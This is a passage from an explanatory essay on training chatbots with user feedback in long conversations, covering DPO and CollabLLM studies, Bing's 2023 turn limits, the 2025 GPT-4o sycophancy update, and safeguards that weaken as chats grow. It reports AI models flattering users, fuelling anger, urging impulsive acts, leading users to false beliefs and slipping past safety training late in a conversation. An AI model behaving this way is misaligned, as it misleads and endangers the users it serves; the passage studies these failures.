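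Live tests are slow, so companies would like to predict their results from stored data. Han and colleagues did this well for heart reactions, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual rates across ten earlier models. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and Amirkhani (2026) found that the raw score of a classifier that predicts engagement gave the wrong direction of change in 31 of 113 later comparisons between versions of a deployed assistant. There were no such errors after they calibrated the score against past live tests and combined it with other steps. A developer who trained on the raw score could therefore reduce engagement while raising the score.

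### Learning from corrections

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified the messages in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. After the fifth turn, the share was 83%. Long conversations therefore contain many corrections, which are absent from the usual comparisons between two replies to a prompt.

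One method has a model rewrite the reply that a user complained about, using the complaint as guidance. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training data came from 1,268 users. An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, considering what each user had seemed to like in the past. Llama 3.1 8B won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after it. Training on rewrites made without the complaints raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the users' feedback accounted for less than a third of the gain.

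Jin and colleagues also ran a test that is missing from the companies' reports. They trained a supervised version on only the preferred rewrites, and it did worse than the DPO version. Both versions learned from the same preferred rewrites, but DPO also learned what to avoid, so the difference comes from the training signal. This is useful evidence for training on preferences rather than copying, but it covers only single replies to recorded histories, and an AI judged them. In a human study, ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred the DPO model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. That result doesn't show whether people would notice the difference between DPO and supervised training.

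The users' feedback also may not match the replies in the training data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team replaced its replies with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A user who asked ChatGPT for more examples may now appear to be complaining about a reply that already has plenty. This mismatch might be one reason filtering mattered so much. The method gained about 23 points on the user-based test with a filter that removed poor rewrites and prompts, but only 2.5 without it.

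*CollabLLM* (2025) trains a model on scores that count the next few simulated turns as well as the current reply. In the human test, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The assistants were the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to be proactive, and the trained model.

Of the people who worked with the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. They also finished 10.4% sooner. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two models rose. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, so the 17.6-point difference in document ratings is roughly two standard errors. The difference is probably real, but Suh's larger study found that the benefit of this kind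 of training depends heavily on the simulated user.

The human test did not include a supervised version. In simulated document editing, supervised training on good conversations raised the score from 32.2 to 35.2, and just instructing the model to be more active raised it to 35.0. The versions with preference training or reinforcement learning scored between 36.4 and 38.5, so either simpler method produced about half or more of their improvement.

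### Microsoft shortens Bing's conversations

The best-known failures in long conversations come from products whose makers have published only part of their training methods. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. It suggested, among other causes, that very long sessions can confuse the model. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, intending to raise the limit later.

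The limit on conversation length is a crude solution to the horizon problem because it stops conversations before most of the model's faults appear, without correcting them. Users' ratings did little to reveal these faults. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days*, 71% of users gave Bing's AI answers a thumbs-up in the same week. Most of those answers may have come early in a session, so the overall rating could be high even if the few very long conversations went wrong.

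Microsoft's *Experience Guide* (2023) describes the model as a next-generation OpenAI language model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for web search, but does not specify how much supervised or preference training it had received. Attributing Bing's behaviour to too little or too much RLHF is therefore a guess. The case also does not isolate the effect of conversation length, because people who kept a chat going for 15 questions were often testing how far they could push it, and a short conversation with the same users might have gone wrong too.

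### The GPT-4o update

Two years later, OpenAI published much more about its own failure. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reinforcement learning that follows supervised fine-tuning combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and other qualities.

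The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in making the model more sycophantic when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

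OpenAI's longer account names several changes and gives no experiment that removes them one at a time, so it is unknown how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The ratings are a plausible cause, consistent with the laboratory results on training for users' approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a simpler explanation, reporting that OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on these ratings. OpenAI's first statement comes close to this, since the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community forum.

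OpenAI's account also undermines any simple conclusion about reinforcement learning, because the company says one reward had been restraining the behaviour that another encouraged. OpenAI did not report testing a supervised version of the same update.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users. Its live tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the model had just been trained to earn such ratings. The test could therefore confirm that the training had worked, but it was poorly suited to detecting that the model had become too eager to please.

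Choosing which model to release can also optimise for approval. A company that trained ten models by supervised learning alone and released the one with the highest approval would be doing this, though much more weakly than with reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the live tests look good.

### Safeguards that weaken

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

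The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so only its behaviour degrades as the transcript gets long. This may happen because most of the safety training used short conversations, because the model follows its own earlier replies, or because it gives in to persistent users. OpenAI didn't say which of these explanations is right or whether the problem comes from supervised or reinforcement learning, but it confirmed that the weakness occurs with real users of a model trained with both.

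Later reports describe improvement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that an updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company put reliability above 95% in longer and harder conversations. That figure is less reassuring if OpenAI counted individual replies. If 95% of replies were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies would still have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad one.

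OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates for cases where risk emerges gradually, through cues that may look harmless one at a time. Such cases give developers a practical reason to evaluate whole conversations, however they train the model.

Researchers outside the companies have tried to infer from transcripts what reward would best explain a chatbot's behavior. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, to conversations in which people told GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika about their vulnerabilities. The method can show that one chatbot tends to go along with users where another pushes back, and whether this changes over weeks of use. It can't show how a company trained its model, because a chatbot trained only to imitate accommodating conversations would also behave as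 if it were pursuing a reward for accommodation.

### Approval and benefit

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of what users like with what might harm them. It used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for three risks: that the chatbot might lead a user towards false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases of taking over decisions occurred in about 0.9% of conversations.

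The team also analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern held across subject areas, so it isn't only due to people rating relationship advice more kindly than failed computer code.

Where the transcript showed signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or judgement in a way that didn't fit their values. Users in the second group often expressed regret, such as one who wrote "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. Users who adopt a false belief have no reason to complain, because they think it is true.

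Asking for ratings later would therefore help with some harms but not others. A week after the lesson, the student may have failed a test and changed their mind about the tutor. Someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory, like Bob in Carroll's example, may still approve of the conversation. Most conversations with a risk of false beliefs became more distorted as they went on, while the other two kinds of risk mostly stayed level. So the harm that users are least likely to report also tends to grow with the length of the conversation.

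Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits to these comparisons. They did not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and they saw only single conversations, not what happened in people's lives afterwards. The classifiers also made mistakes. The share of risky interactions in the rated data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

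Ratings can overstate satisfaction if satisfied customers are more likely to leave them. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company, only 537 of which ended with a rating. It used a language model to estimate satisfaction from the transcripts. The estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who left a rating and 2.91 for those who didn't. If these estimates are right, the average across all conversations was about 2.95, and a model trained on the ratings would learn mainly from the 6% of customers who left them and were more satisfied on average.

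Outside judges don't automatically solve the problem. In the study of practical tasks, three annotators read 100 conversations, 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5, and gave an average rating of 2.7, compared with the users' average of 3. The annotators were stricter, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether users got what they needed.

A preference model trained on more than users' approval may at least avoid making things worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit one of the three risks from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen one was risky. The preference model didn't favour risky replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't reduce them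 much either, although safer replies were often available among the 32.
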